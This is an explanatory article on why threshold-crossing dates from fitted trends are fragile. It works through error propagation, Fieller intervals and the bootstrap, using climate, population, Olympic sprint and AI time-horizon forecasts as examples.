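# Why threshold-crossing dates are fragile and what forecasters should report instead

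## What a threshold-crossing date is and how one is calculated

A threshold-crossing date is the time at which a changing quantity reaches a stated level, called the threshold. The threshold might be 1.5 °C of global warming, the last free bed in a hospital, or an AI system that can finish a day's skilled work on its own. Climate scientists, demographers, epidemiologists, engineers and AI researchers all publish such dates. Some come from expert judgement, but most of those based on data are calculated by measuring the quantity, fitting a trend to the measurements, choosing a threshold, and solving for when the trend reaches it.

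### From data to a date

The Copernicus Climate Change Service (C3S), which monitors the climate for the European Union, runs a web tool that estimates when global warming will reach 1.5 °C, the more ambitious of the two limits in the Paris Agreement. *Assessing global warming with the C3S Global Temperature Trend Monitor* (Burggraaff, 2025) explains the calculation step by step.

The measurements are monthly global average temperatures from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from 1940 onwards. Warming is measured from 1850–1900, which stands in for the pre-industrial climate, but ERA5 does not reach back that far. So the tool compares each month with the 1991–2020 average and adds an offset for the warming between 1850–1900 and 1991–2020. The offset averages 0.88 °C over the year, and estimates from three longer temperature records range from 0.80 to 0.94 °C.

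Next comes the trend. The tool fits a straight line to 30 years of monthly figures by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total of squared distances from the data. For January 1995 to January 2025 the line starts at 0.604 °C and rises by 0.00214 °C a month, or 0.0257 °C a year. That rate of rise is the slope. With the threshold at 1.5 °C, the line has 0.896 °C to climb from its starting point, and at 0.00214 °C a month the climb takes a little under 419 months. Counting from January 1995, that gives November or December 2029. For any straight line,

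time to crossing = (threshold − starting level) ÷ slope.

The tool's makers intend it to illustrate warming rather than predict it, but researchers also use extrapolation to make predictions. *Global warming less than 1.5 °C is already a thing of the past* (Ten Brinke, 2026) summarises two recent analyses. One extends the faster warming rate since 2011 and projects that the world will cross 1.5 °C by 2028. The other uses observations and model projections, and gives dates of 2029 for 1.5 °C and 2042 for 2 °C.

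The late-2029 date is a trend crossing, the point when the fitted line reaches the threshold. Actual temperatures vary above and below that line, so the first crossing, when the temperature itself reaches the threshold, can come years earlier.

### Fixed levels, meeting trends and peaks

The 1.5 °C question is about when a trend will reach a fixed level. *Error estimation and uncertainty quantification for first time to a threshold value* (Chaudhry, Estep and colleagues, 2020) treats this problem for any system that changes according to known equations. Its examples include a chemical reaching a given concentration and a tsunami reaching a given height at a point on the coast. The level can also be a score on a test. AI researchers measure a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters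 Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) includes forecasts of when that horizon will reach eight hours at 80% success. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave even odds of 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and 2037 for the public.

In other cases the threshold moves too. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that by 2080 people aged 65 or older will outnumber children under 18. This is an intersection date, the time at which two trends meet. The calculation is almost the same, except that forecasters subtract one trend from the other and find when the difference reaches zero. For two straight lines, the time left until they meet is the current gap between them divided by the difference between their slopes.

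A well-known intersection date comes from athletics. A study in *Nature*, led by Andy Tatem of Oxford, plotted a century of winning times in the Olympic 100 metres and extended the men's and women's trends forward (University of Southampton, 2004). The trends cross by the 2156 Games, where the women's winner would run 8.079 seconds and the men's 8.098. The study also gave a range, from the 2064 Games to those of 2788. Some pairs of trends have no intersection date. In a later analysis, *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games*, each sex's times level off towards a limit and the gap settles at about 14%, so the equation for the crossing date has no solution.

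The date of a peak is also a threshold-crossing date, because a quantity peaks when its growth falls through zero. If a country adds 60,000 people this year and 1,000 fewer each year after that, its growth reaches zero and its population peaks in 60 years. The United Nations calculates peak dates with far more detailed models of births, deaths and migration, and expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

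### An example in round numbers

Suppose an index is 40 points below its threshold and rises 4 points a year. The central date is then 40 ÷ 4 = 10 years away.

The gap and the slope are both estimates from limited data, so neither is exact. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in such an estimate. In this example, the 40-point gap has a standard error of 4 points, so a fresh set of measurements would typically miss the true gap by about 4 points. We compare two cases that differ only in the standard error of the slope, which is 1 point a year in the steady case and 2 in the noisy case.

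We also assume that the errors are normal (they follow a bell curve) and independent (the error in the gap doesn't help predict the error in the slope). Real fits don't fully meet these assumptions. In the Copernicus calculation, the starting level and the slope have a correlation of −0.87, because a line that starts lower has to climb faster to pass through the same data.

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With normal errors, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval for the gap is roughly 32 to 48 points. For the slope, it is about 2 to 6 points a year in the steady case and 0.1 to 7.9 in the noisy one.

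Burggraaff calculates a standard error of 10 months for the date of the 1.5 °C crossing, which gives a range of February 2029 to October 2030. This range extends one standard error each way, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The standard error covers only the scatter of monthly temperatures around the line. It excludes uncertainty about the pre-industrial baseline, whose effect on the date Burggraaff estimates at two to four years.

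So far the index has risen by the same number of points each year, but many quantities grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor in equal stretches of time. Their speed can be stated as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the time horizon at 50% success had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023. Its older set of test tasks had given 165.3 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. At the newer rate, going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or about 392 days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

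The same method works for exponential growth, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line over time. If the index were a logarithmic scale on which every 4 points stood for one doubling, the underlying quantity would double every year, and the 40-point gap would be ten doublings, a factor of 1,024. The central date would still be 10 years away.

### One curve, two readings

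If we take the standard errors to describe how far the true gap and slope may lie from the estimates, we can calculate the chance that the trend has crossed by any given year, as well as the single estimate of 10 years. After *t* years the trend is expected to have risen 4*t* points, leaving an expected gap of 40 − 4*t*. The standard error of that remaining gap combines the error in today's gap with the error in the slope multiplied by *t*. It is √(4² + *t*²) in the steady case and √(4² + (2*t*)²) in the noisy case. The chance that the trend has crossed by year *t* is the chance that the remaining gap is zero or less.

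Take year 12 in the steady case. The trend should by then be 8 points past the threshold, with a standard error of √(16 + 144), about 12.6. Eight points is 0.63 standard errors, and a normal distribution has 74% of its probability on the right side of that line. The same sum for other years gives a curve that climbs over time:

| Years from now | Chance of having crossed, steady case | Chance of having crossed, noisy case |
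|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 8 | 19% | 31% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 74% | 63% |
| 15 | 90% | 75% |
| 20 | 98% | 84% |

Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution function. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) uses one to give the chance that a machine's vibration will have passed its safety limit by each future moment.

One way to read the curve is to pick a probability and read off a date. The date at 10% is the 10th percentile, and the date at 50% is the 50th percentile, or median. In the steady case, the 10th percentile is 7.3 years away and the 90th is 15 years away. The median is 10 years away in both cases. The other way is to pick a date and read off a probability. This gives the probability by a date, such as "a 74% chance within 12 years".

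The median can differ from the mode, which is the single most likely moment for the crossing and falls where the curve climbs most steeply. The median is 10 years away in both the steady and noisy cases, but the mode is about 9 years away in the steady case and a little over 7 in the noisy one. People easily confuse the two. One of the maps in the National Hurricane Center's *Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics* is labeled "Most Likely Arrival Time", but the Center defines this as the time that the winds are equally likely to begin before or after, which is the median.

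Those maps use both readings. For each storm, the Center's model generates 1,000 plausible scenarios from the official forecast and the record of past forecast errors. The Center uses these scenarios to calculate a 10% time, the "earliest reasonable" arrival, for people who must not be late with their preparations, and a 50% time for people willing to take more risk. It can lay both times over a map of the probability that the winds will arrive at all within five days. The map shows no time where that probability is below 5%.

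That last rule matters because a curve may level off well short of 100%, which the index example mostly doesn't show. In the spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. (The definition required a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.) If that does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Quoting 2050 without that condition is misleading, because the overall chance by then is roughly 40% (80% of 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The United Nations likewise publishes a probability next to its mid-2080s date for peak world population. It gives an 80% chance that the peak comes this century,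 up from about 30% in its estimates of a decade earlier.

A forecaster can read the curve from probability to year or from year to probability. The two are mathematically equivalent, but people answer differently depending on which they are asked for. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, put some questions as "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and others as "what is the chance within 25 years?" The paper calls the two forms logically equivalent, yet the wording shifted the answers to every prediction question in the survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, assigning each person one wording at random. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 17 years away for researchers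 asked to name years and 34 years away for those asked to name probabilities. There is no agreed view on which wording produces the better forecast, so readers should check which one was used to get a survey date.

### Why people ask for dates

A date is easy to remember and short enough to fit in a budget line, a contract or a headline, where a curve would not. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2025) point out in *When will it happen?* that planning and investment depend on knowing whether and when an event will happen. Their examples are flood peaks, the failure of machine parts, patients' life expectancy and loan defaults.

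Often the date that matters most to users is an earlier one, which they get by counting back from the crossing. An emergency manager has to decide when to begin and finish an evacuation, and preparing usually becomes too dangerous once tropical-storm-force winds arrive. Coastal officials therefore inferred a single arrival time from hurricane forecasts long before the National Hurricane Center published one. When the Center tested designs for showing arrival times, 73% of emergency managers preferred a specific label such as "Monday 2 pm" to a general one such as "Monday afternoon" (National Hurricane Center, 2017).

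## How small errors in a trend become large errors in a date

If a fitted curve runs slightly too high, it reaches the threshold too early. How much too early depends on how steep the curve is when it gets there, because a steep curve covers a small vertical distance quickly and a nearly flat one takes a long time over it. For small errors,

error in the date ≈ vertical error in the curve ÷ slope at the crossing.

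The index from the previous section rises 4 points a year, so a 2-point error moves its crossing date by six months. If the index rose half a point a year, the same error would move the date by four years. At the Copernicus tool's fitted rate of 0.0257 °C a year, an error of 0.1 °C in the pre-industrial baseline moves the 1.5 °C date by almost four years.

Numerical analysts call a result ill-conditioned when slight changes in its inputs change it greatly. Driscoll and Braun, in *The rootfinding problem*, test for this by shifting a whole function up or down by a constant and finding how far its root (the point where the function equals zero) moves. For a small shift, the root moves by the shift divided by the slope. A crossing date is the root of the curve minus the threshold, so a small error in the curve moves the date further when the curve is flatter at the crossing.

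Chaudhry and colleagues prove a version that also holds for larger errors. On the calculated crossing date, the calculated curve is at the threshold and the true curve misses it by some error *e*. If the true curve's slope always exceeds some minimum *M* between the two crossings, the calculated and true crossing dates differ by at most *e* ÷ *M*.

### The general formula

Write *x*(*t*; *θ*) for the height of a fitted curve at time *t*, where *θ* stands for the curve's parameters (for a straight line, its starting level and slope). The crossing date *T* is the time at which *x*(*T*; *θ*) = *C*, where *C* is the threshold. A small change in the parameters changes the height of the curve, and *T* has to move to restore the equality. Differentiating both sides with respect to *θ* and rearranging gives

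∇*T* = (∇*C* − ∇*x*) ÷ *x*′(*T*).

The gradient ∇ lists the effect of a small change in each parameter, and *x*′(*T*) is the slope of *x* at the crossing. In ∇*x*, time stays fixed at *T*.

Jin (2026), in *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology*, states the formula this way for satellite records of plant growth. Ecologists often date the start of a growing season by when greenness has completed 10% of its seasonal rise. They estimate that level from the same curve, so an error in the curve also moves the threshold, and ∇*C* accounts for that movement. For a fixed threshold such as 1.5 °C, ∇*C* is zero. *Modeling and sensitivity analysis methodology for hybrid dynamical systems* (2017) gives a theorem with the same kind of ratio for the timing of events in systems that combine smooth motion with sudden changes.

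The formula breaks down where the slope is zero. *Prior-Based Multi-Voltage Threshold Sampling as a Structured Inverse Problem* (2026) deals with the times at which a signal crosses preset voltages. It avoids the problem by allowing only signals that peak above every threshold, so no crossing occurs at the peak, where the signal is flat.

The size of the date error depends on where the threshold sits on the curve. Jin's S-shaped growth curve is steepest halfway up and flattens towards both ends, so the same error in greenness causes 2.78 times as much error in the date at 10% of the rise as at 50%. In one of Jin's simulated seasons, the greenness index climbs by 0.7 in total. It rises by 0.014 a day at the halfway point and by 0.005 a day at the 10% point, so an error of 0.03 shifts the date by about two days at halfway and six days at 10%. Jin then fitted curves to 200 such seasons, with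 random noise of that size and one reading every 12 days. Each fit pooled 17 readings, which reduced the typical date error to 1.6 days at halfway and 3.1 days at 10%. Pooling also reduced the ratio between the two errors from 2.78 to about 2.

### Straight lines

For a straight line, an error in today's level moves the date by that error divided by the slope, and so does an error in the threshold. It makes no difference how far away the crossing is. A slope error behaves differently because it accumulates. A line that rises 1 point a year too slowly is 10 points too low after ten years, and it's those 10 points that we divide by the slope. So for small errors,

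shift in the date ≈ slope error × time to the crossing ÷ slope.

The table applies both rules to an index that rises 4 points a year.

| Gap today | Wait | Shift from a 4-point error in level or threshold | Shift from a slope error of 1 point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| 40 points | 10 years | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 80 points | 20 years | 1 year | 5 years |

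Errors in the level and the slope contribute equally to the error in the date when the wait is four years, the level error divided by the slope error. For closer thresholds, forecasters gain most by measuring the current level better. For more distant ones, they need a better estimate of the slope, which usually requires a longer record.

The shifts in the last column are approximations for small errors, and they are already inaccurate when a slope estimated at 4 points a year is off by 1. With a 40-point gap, the estimated wait is 10 years. If the true slope is 5, the wait is 8 years, and if it's 3, the wait is 13.3 years, so the date moves 2 years earlier or 3.3 years later. If the true slope is 2, the wait is 20 years, and if it's zero, the index never crosses the threshold. Errors in the slope can therefore make the crossing much later than forecast, but

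 not as much earlier.

Errors in level and slope can also reinforce each other. If they are independent, the steady case from the previous section (standard errors of 4 points and 1 point a year) gives the date a standard error of about 2.7 years. But forecasters often read today's level off the end of the same fitted line that supplies the slope. A line that is too steep then tends to end too high as well, so both errors bring the crossing forward. With a correlation of 0.87 the standard error of the date rises to 3.4 years. (The Copernicus correlation was negative because it used the level at the start of the line.)

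If a trend is a straight line, a gap that is 10% too large makes the wait 10% too long. But when the gap is a small difference between two large numbers, a small percentage error in the index becomes a large percentage error in the gap. Suppose the index stands at 960, the threshold is 1,000, and the index rises 4 points a year, so the wait is ten years. A 1% error in measuring the index is 9.6 points, which moves the date by 2.4 years, or 24% of the wait.

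### Exponential growth

A quantity that grows exponentially reaches its threshold after

time to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level).

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current level. If the estimate of the current level is wrong by a factor of *k*, the date moves by log₂(*k*) doubling times. A factor of 2 moves it by one doubling time and a factor of 10 by 3.3, however far away the threshold is. An error in the doubling time, however, changes the whole wait proportionally, so if doublings take 10% longer than expected, the wait is 10% longer.

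Ten doublings of the AI time horizon would take 4.5 years at the doubling time estimated from METR's older set of test tasks, but the interval around that estimate gives a range of 3.5 to 5.8 years. By contrast, misjudging the current horizon by a factor of two would move the crossing date by less than six months.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how large the two kinds of error might be. METR's analysis treats the times people take on its tasks as exact, and ErnestScribbler reran it treating them as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

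An error of a factor of 2.3 in the current horizon shifts the crossing date by 1.2 doubling times. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts it as much only when the threshold is twelve doublings away, or about 4,000 times the current horizon. On these figures, uncertainty about the current horizon matters more for any closer threshold. The comparison depends on whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. If METR did, the doubling time itself could be off.

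The threshold can also be uncertain by a large factor because its definition is loose. "Succeeds 80% of the time on month-long tasks" could refer to a month-long task of average difficulty or to one picked at random. The second standard is tougher because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that horizons under the two definitions differ by roughly a factor of ten. In its forecasts, using the tougher definition delays the crossing by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the growth curve.

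### Trends that meet

To estimate when two trends will cross, forecasters divide the gap between them by the difference between their slopes. That difference can be tiny even when both trends are steep, and its percentage uncertainty is often much larger than that of either slope.

Suppose index A stands at 100 and rises 3 points a year, while index B stands at 120 and rises 2.5 points a year. A gains half a point a year on B and catches up in 40 years. Suppose also that each slope has a standard error of 0.2 points a year. That is accurate enough for a good forecast of A alone. A should reach a fixed level of 120 in 6.7 years, and moving its slope one standard error either way gives a range of 6.3 to 7.1 years.

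The meeting date is much less certain. If the two slope errors are independent, they combine to a standard error of 0.28 on a difference of only 0.5, so one standard error either way gives a range of 26 to 92 years. There is also about a 4% chance that A isn't gaining on B, in which case the trends never meet. Errors in level matter more too. A 2-point error in the gap between A and B shifts the meeting date by four years, while a 2-point error in A's distance from a fixed level shifts the date A reaches it by eight months.

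If B rose 2.75 points a year, the central date would be 80 years away and the chance that the trends never meet would be about 19%. The standard error of the difference would then be larger than the difference, so the calculated date would be close to arbitrary. The range for the Olympic sprint forecast in the previous section is lopsided in the same way, running from 92 years before the central date to 632 years after it.

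If the same faulty instrument measured both A and B, much of that shared error would cancel when one trend is subtracted from the other. In the first example, a correlation of 0.9 between the two slope errors narrows the range from 26–92 years to 34–49. Forecasters should therefore estimate the trend in the difference directly where they can, rather than fit two trends separately and treat their errors as independent.

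### Peaks

At a peak the slope is zero, so dividing by it no longer works. What matters instead is the curvature, written *f*″, which is the rate at which the slope changes. Close to the peak, the curve lies below its maximum by about ½|*f*″| × (time from the peak)². If a forecaster can't tell apart two heights that differ by less than *ε*, the peak could be anywhere within about

√(2*ε* ÷ |*f*″|)

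of the estimated time, even though its height is known to within *ε*. (If the curve could be too high by *ε* at one moment and too low by *ε* at another, the range is about 1.4 times as wide.)

The population in the previous section's example, whose yearly growth shrinks by 1,000 people each year, peaks in 60 years at 1.8 million above today's level. Suppose demographers can't distinguish populations that differ by less than 50,000. The formula gives √(100,000 ÷ 1,000) = 10, so the peak could come anywhere from year 50 to year 70. Yet they know the peak population to within 50,000 people, which is less than 3% of the growth they expect. Because of the square root, they would need to cut the population error to a quarter, or 12,500 people, to halve the ten-year margin.

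Programmers have the same problem when they search for the minimum of a function. GNU's *One Dimensional Minimization*, part of the manual for a numerical software library, notes that any algorithm can have difficulty locating a minimum to full precision. A computer that stores numbers to 16 digits can typically find the position of a minimum to only about eight digits.

Demographers can date a population peak more accurately if they measure growth directly. The original rule then applies to growth, with zero as the threshold and the curvature of the population trend as the slope. In this example, an error of 5,000 people a year in estimated growth moves the estimated peak by five years.

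The error-over-slope rule is also unreliable for thresholds just below a peak. For example, suppose a projection reaches a threshold 1.75 million above today's population in year 50, while still rising by 10,000 a year. According to the rule, an error of 50,000 people should move the date by five years. If the true curve is 50,000 higher, the crossing comes about four years early. If it's 50,000 lower, the population peaks at the threshold in year 60, ten years late. If it's any lower, the population never reaches the threshold.

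The projected population crosses this threshold again in year 70, on the way down. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that their method can estimate the distance to the wrong crossing when a curve crosses a threshold more than once and the numerical solution is poor.

### When the date is sturdier than the level

The same arithmetic supports an objection to treating dates as fragile. Dividing an error in the level by a large slope gives a small error in the date, so when growth is steep, a forecaster may know the crossing date quite well but the level on any given day badly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) makes this argument for time horizons. With a doubling time of about seven months, a tenfold measurement error would change the arrival date of a capability by only around two years.

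Measurements of horizons are rough. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, but that is only about three and a half doublings. If horizons double every 130.8 days, as METR later estimated, a forecaster who was sure of the growth rate could extrapolate from this one measurement and expect to be at most about nine months too late or six months too early.

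The level is so uncertain partly because a horizon is itself a crossing point. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to a system's success rate on tasks of increasing length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. If success falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, a 10-point error in the success rate changes the horizon by a factor of two. METR has few very long tasks for estimating the curve, and since May 2026 its page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

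Forecasts of the level can also change quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, expected more than 100 hours. Her forecast rose more than fourfold in under two months. At METR's later doubling time, a fourfold change in level shifts the crossing date by about nine months.

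A steep trend protects a forecast date much less against errors in the growth rate than against errors in the level. When METR fitted its 2025 trend only to data from 2024 and 2025, the date for month-long tasks moved about 2.5 years earlier, a bigger shift than METR expected from a tenfold error in level. The slope that matters is also the one at the crossing, which may differ from today's. METR's 2026 note gives an example from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing one parameter, which controls how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, can move the arrival of the first fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050.

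Whether the date or the level is sturdier depends on how much error in each the user can accept. Near the crossing, the error in the level is roughly the slope times the error in the date. The date is therefore the sturdier quantity when

slope at the crossing > acceptable error in level ÷ acceptable error in date.

Suppose a planner can accept an error of 0.1 °C in a warming forecast or two years in its date. The planner should then rely more on the temperature forecast if warming is slower than 0.05 °C a year, as it is at 0.0257 °C a year, and more on the date if warming is faster. For exponential growth, we measure the level in doublings. If someone can accept an error of a factor of two in the AI time horizon or six months in the date, the corresponding rate is one doubling every six months. At the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, the level was more reliable for this person.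 At a doubling time of 130.8 days, the date is more reliable, as it would be for a hospital facing an epidemic that doubles every few days. At a peak, the level is always more reliable because the slope is zero.

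## Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Forecasters who attach an error to a crossing date often use the delta method, which assumes that errors in the gap and the slope are small enough for the date to respond to them in a straight line. The date is the gap divided by the slope, so if the two errors are independent, their percentage sizes combine like this:

standard error of date ≈ date × √((SE of gap ÷ gap)² + (SE of slope ÷ slope)²).

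The index from the earlier sections is 40 points below its threshold and rises 4 points a year, so the central estimate is that it will cross in 10 years. The gap has a standard error of 4 points, or 10%. In the steady case, the slope has a standard error of 1 point a year, or 25%. The standard error of the time to crossing is therefore √(10² + 25²), or about 27%, which is 2.7 years. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 4.7 to 15.3 years. In the noisy case, the slope has a standard error of 50%, so the time to crossing has a standard error of 5.1 years and the interval runs from 0 to 20 years.

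The second interval makes little sense. It begins today, although today's gap is ten standard errors wide, and it ends at year 20, when there is still a 16% chance that the trend hasn't crossed the threshold. If the true gap and slope are 40 and 4, and a forecaster repeats the forecast many times with fresh data, the delta-method interval will miss the true date about 7% of the time in the steady case and 11% in the noisy one, instead of the nominal 5%. Nearly all the misses happen because the interval ends too early. When the estimated slope is too steep by chance, the estimated date is too early and its standard error is too small, because the slope is in the denominator of both.

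### Fieller's method

The statistician Edgar Fieller found a way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio without assuming that the ratio is normally distributed. His method works for a crossing date.

1. Choose a candidate date, *t* years away.
2. Calculate the gap that should remain by then, 40 − 4*t*, and its standard error, which is √(4² + *t*²) in the steady case.
3. If *t* is the true crossing date, the true remaining gap is zero. Keep *t* if the estimated gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and reject it otherwise.
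4. Do this for every possible date. The dates that survive form the 95% confidence set.

In the steady case, the index is expected to be 20 points short of the threshold in year 5, with a standard error of 6.4. That gap is 3.1 standard errors from zero, so the confidence interval for the crossing date excludes year 5. By year 15 the index is expected to be 20 points past the threshold, but the standard error has grown to 15.5. The gap is then only 1.3 standard errors, so the interval includes year 15. It excludes year 25, when the index is expected to be 60 points past the threshold, or 2.4 standard errors.

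The ends of the set are the dates that only just survive, where

(40 − 4*t*)² = 1.96² × (4² + *t*²).

This is a quadratic equation with solutions at 6.3 and 20.0 years. In the noisy case, (2*t*)² replaces *t*², and the solutions are 4.9 and 500 years. Under the assumptions of the example, the remaining gap is normal because it is a sum of normal errors, so the method captures the true date in exactly 95% of repeated samples. If the errors in gap and slope are correlated, the standard error in step 2 needs an extra term, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

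The upper limit of 500 years follows from the curve in the first section. Fieller's limits are the years in which the chance of having crossed passes 2.5% and 97.5%. In the noisy case, there is a 2.3% chance that the slope is zero or negative and the trend never crosses, so the curve levels off at 97.7% and takes 500 years to pass 97.5%.

| Standard error of slope | Delta method, years | Fieller's method, years |
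|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.7 to 15.3 | 6.3 to 20.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 to 17.6 | 5.5 to 38 |
| 1.9 | 0.5 to 19.5 | 5.0 to 145 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 to 20.0 | 4.9 to 500 |
| 2.1 | −0.5 to 20.5 | 4.7 to no upper end |

The delta-method interval barely changes over the last three rows, while Fieller's upper limit goes from 145 years to 500 and then disappears. With a standard error of 2.1, a slope of 4 is only 1.9 standard errors above zero. Its own 95% interval therefore includes zero, and a flat trend never reaches the threshold. Fieller's method then keeps every date from 4.7 years onwards. (It also keeps dates more than 345 years in the past, when a gently falling line would have been at the threshold.)

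The set can even include every date, as it does when the gap is 4 points with a standard error of 4 and the slope is 2 points a year with a standard error of 2. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many samples, some more informative than others, so a particular 95% set can be certain to contain the true date, though some people find this absurd. When the data can't rule out any date, a set that includes them all represents the data fairly, and the forecaster needs either more data or a different question.

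### Why a bounded interval can't be guaranteed

A better method wouldn't remove the problem. In 1987, Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved that no confidence interval can have both a finite average length and a guaranteed coverage above zero in a class of problems that includes ratios of this kind and solving a fitted line for the time when it reaches a level. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the truth, and it is guaranteed if it holds for every possible true gap and slope. A method that always gives a finite interval will almost always miss the truth for some values of the true gap and slope.

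Those true values are slopes close to zero. With the same 40-point gap and the steady case's standard errors, a true slope of 0.1 points a year puts the true crossing 400 years away. The estimated slope will typically be about 1 point away from the true one, in either direction, and a slope of 1 gives a date only 40 years away. The delta-method interval contains the true date about 35% of the time. If the true slope is 0.01, the crossing is 4,000 years away and coverage falls to about 11%, and it keeps falling as the slope gets smaller. The forecaster can't tell from the data which of these slopes is the true one.

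Forecasters can avoid the theorem's conclusion if they know something about the slope that isn't in the data. If physics or accounting guarantees that the index rises by at least 2 points a year, the crossing can't be much more than 20 years away. The interval's upper limit then comes from that guarantee, so the forecaster should report the guarantee along with the interval.

### The Olympic sprint forecast

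Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004), in *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, forecast, as described earlier, that women sprinters would overtake men at the 2156 Games. They fitted one straight line to the men's winning times and another to the women's, after finding that more complicated curves did not fit significantly better. They computed the 95% interval, from the 2064 Games to the 2788 Games, by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation that draws many plausible pairs of lines. An interval computed this way can be lopsided, as Fieller's can.

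The crossing date comes from dividing the gap between the two lines by the rate at which it closes, and both can be calculated from the published figures. For 2008, the lines gave 10.57 seconds for women and 9.73 for men, a gap of 0.84 seconds. For 2156, they gave 8.079 and 8.098. The women's time falls by 0.0168 seconds a year and the men's by 0.0110, so the gap closes at 0.0058 seconds a year. Dividing 0.84 by 0.0058 gives 145 years. If the gap closed at 0.0011 seconds a year instead, the lines would meet around 2788. The two rates differ by less than 0.005 seconds a year, and the men's and women's winning times vary by far more than that from one Games to the next.

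*Nature* printed two replies. Rice (2004), in *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, pointed out that on the same analysis sprinters would record times below zero in about 2636, when the women's line reaches zero. That is some 150 years before the upper end of the interval. In the other reply, a holder of the world high-jump record for women over 50 objected that one result per Games is a very small and variable data set. She wrote that averaging the ten best performances of each year would supply 40 times as much data and clearly show a curve, which she expected because a fourth weekly training session improves an athlete less than the third did.

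Later results have favoured the critics. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, reports that the gap between men's and women's world records in running essentially stopped narrowing in the 1980s. The women's trend line gave 10.30 seconds for 2024, but the Olympic record was 10.61, slower than the line's figure for 2008. The interval of more than 700 years allowed for large errors in the two slopes but not for the possibility that the trends weren't straight, which the next section covers.

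### The bootstrap

Fieller's method needs a formula for the remaining gap and its standard error. Complicated trends may have no convenient formula, so many forecasters instead use the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The bootstrap treats the data as a stand-in for the population they came from and measures how much the estimate varies between samples drawn from those data.

1. From *n* observations, draw *n* at random, returning each one before drawing the next. Some observations will appear more than once, and in a large data set about 37% won't appear at all.
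2. Fit the trend again to this new data set.
3. Solve for the crossing date. If the new trend never reaches the threshold, record "never".
4. Repeat several thousand times and sort the results from the earliest date to the latest, with "never" at the end. Out of 10,000 results, the 250th and the 9,750th mark a 95% interval.

For the index we have only a gap, a slope and their standard errors, so we use a parametric bootstrap, drawing the gaps and slopes directly from normal distributions. The share of draws that have crossed the threshold by each year reproduces the curve from the first section, apart from random variation. The interval should therefore be close to Fieller's, which is about 6.3 to 20 years in the steady case and 4.9 to 500 years in the noisy one.

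The upper limit will vary between runs, though. Of 10,000 draws, about 228 have a slope of zero or less and never cross the threshold. If chance raises that number to 250 or so, the 9,750th result, which sets the upper limit, is also "never". This happens in roughly one run in fifteen, so one forecaster could report an upper limit of several hundred years and another, using the same method and data, could report infinity.

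### Data that are correlated

Observations in many series depend on the ones before them, so drawing them one at a time, as if they were independent, understates the uncertainty. In global temperature, for example, a warm month tends to follow a warm month because the ocean stores heat, and an El Niño can keep temperatures above the trend for a year. If a forecaster draws single months, these runs disappear from the resampled data, the refitted slopes vary too little, and the interval for the date is too narrow.

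Ignoring correlation between errors can make the standard error much too small. Suppose each error has a correlation of 0.6 with the one before it, and the correlation fades geometrically as the errors get further apart. In a long series, the true variance of the slope is then (1 + 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 4 times the variance calculated without the correlation, so the true standard error is twice as large. The standard errors in the steady and noisy cases of the index example differ by this same factor, so a forecaster who overlooked the correlation would report an upper limit of 20 years when the correct figure was 500.

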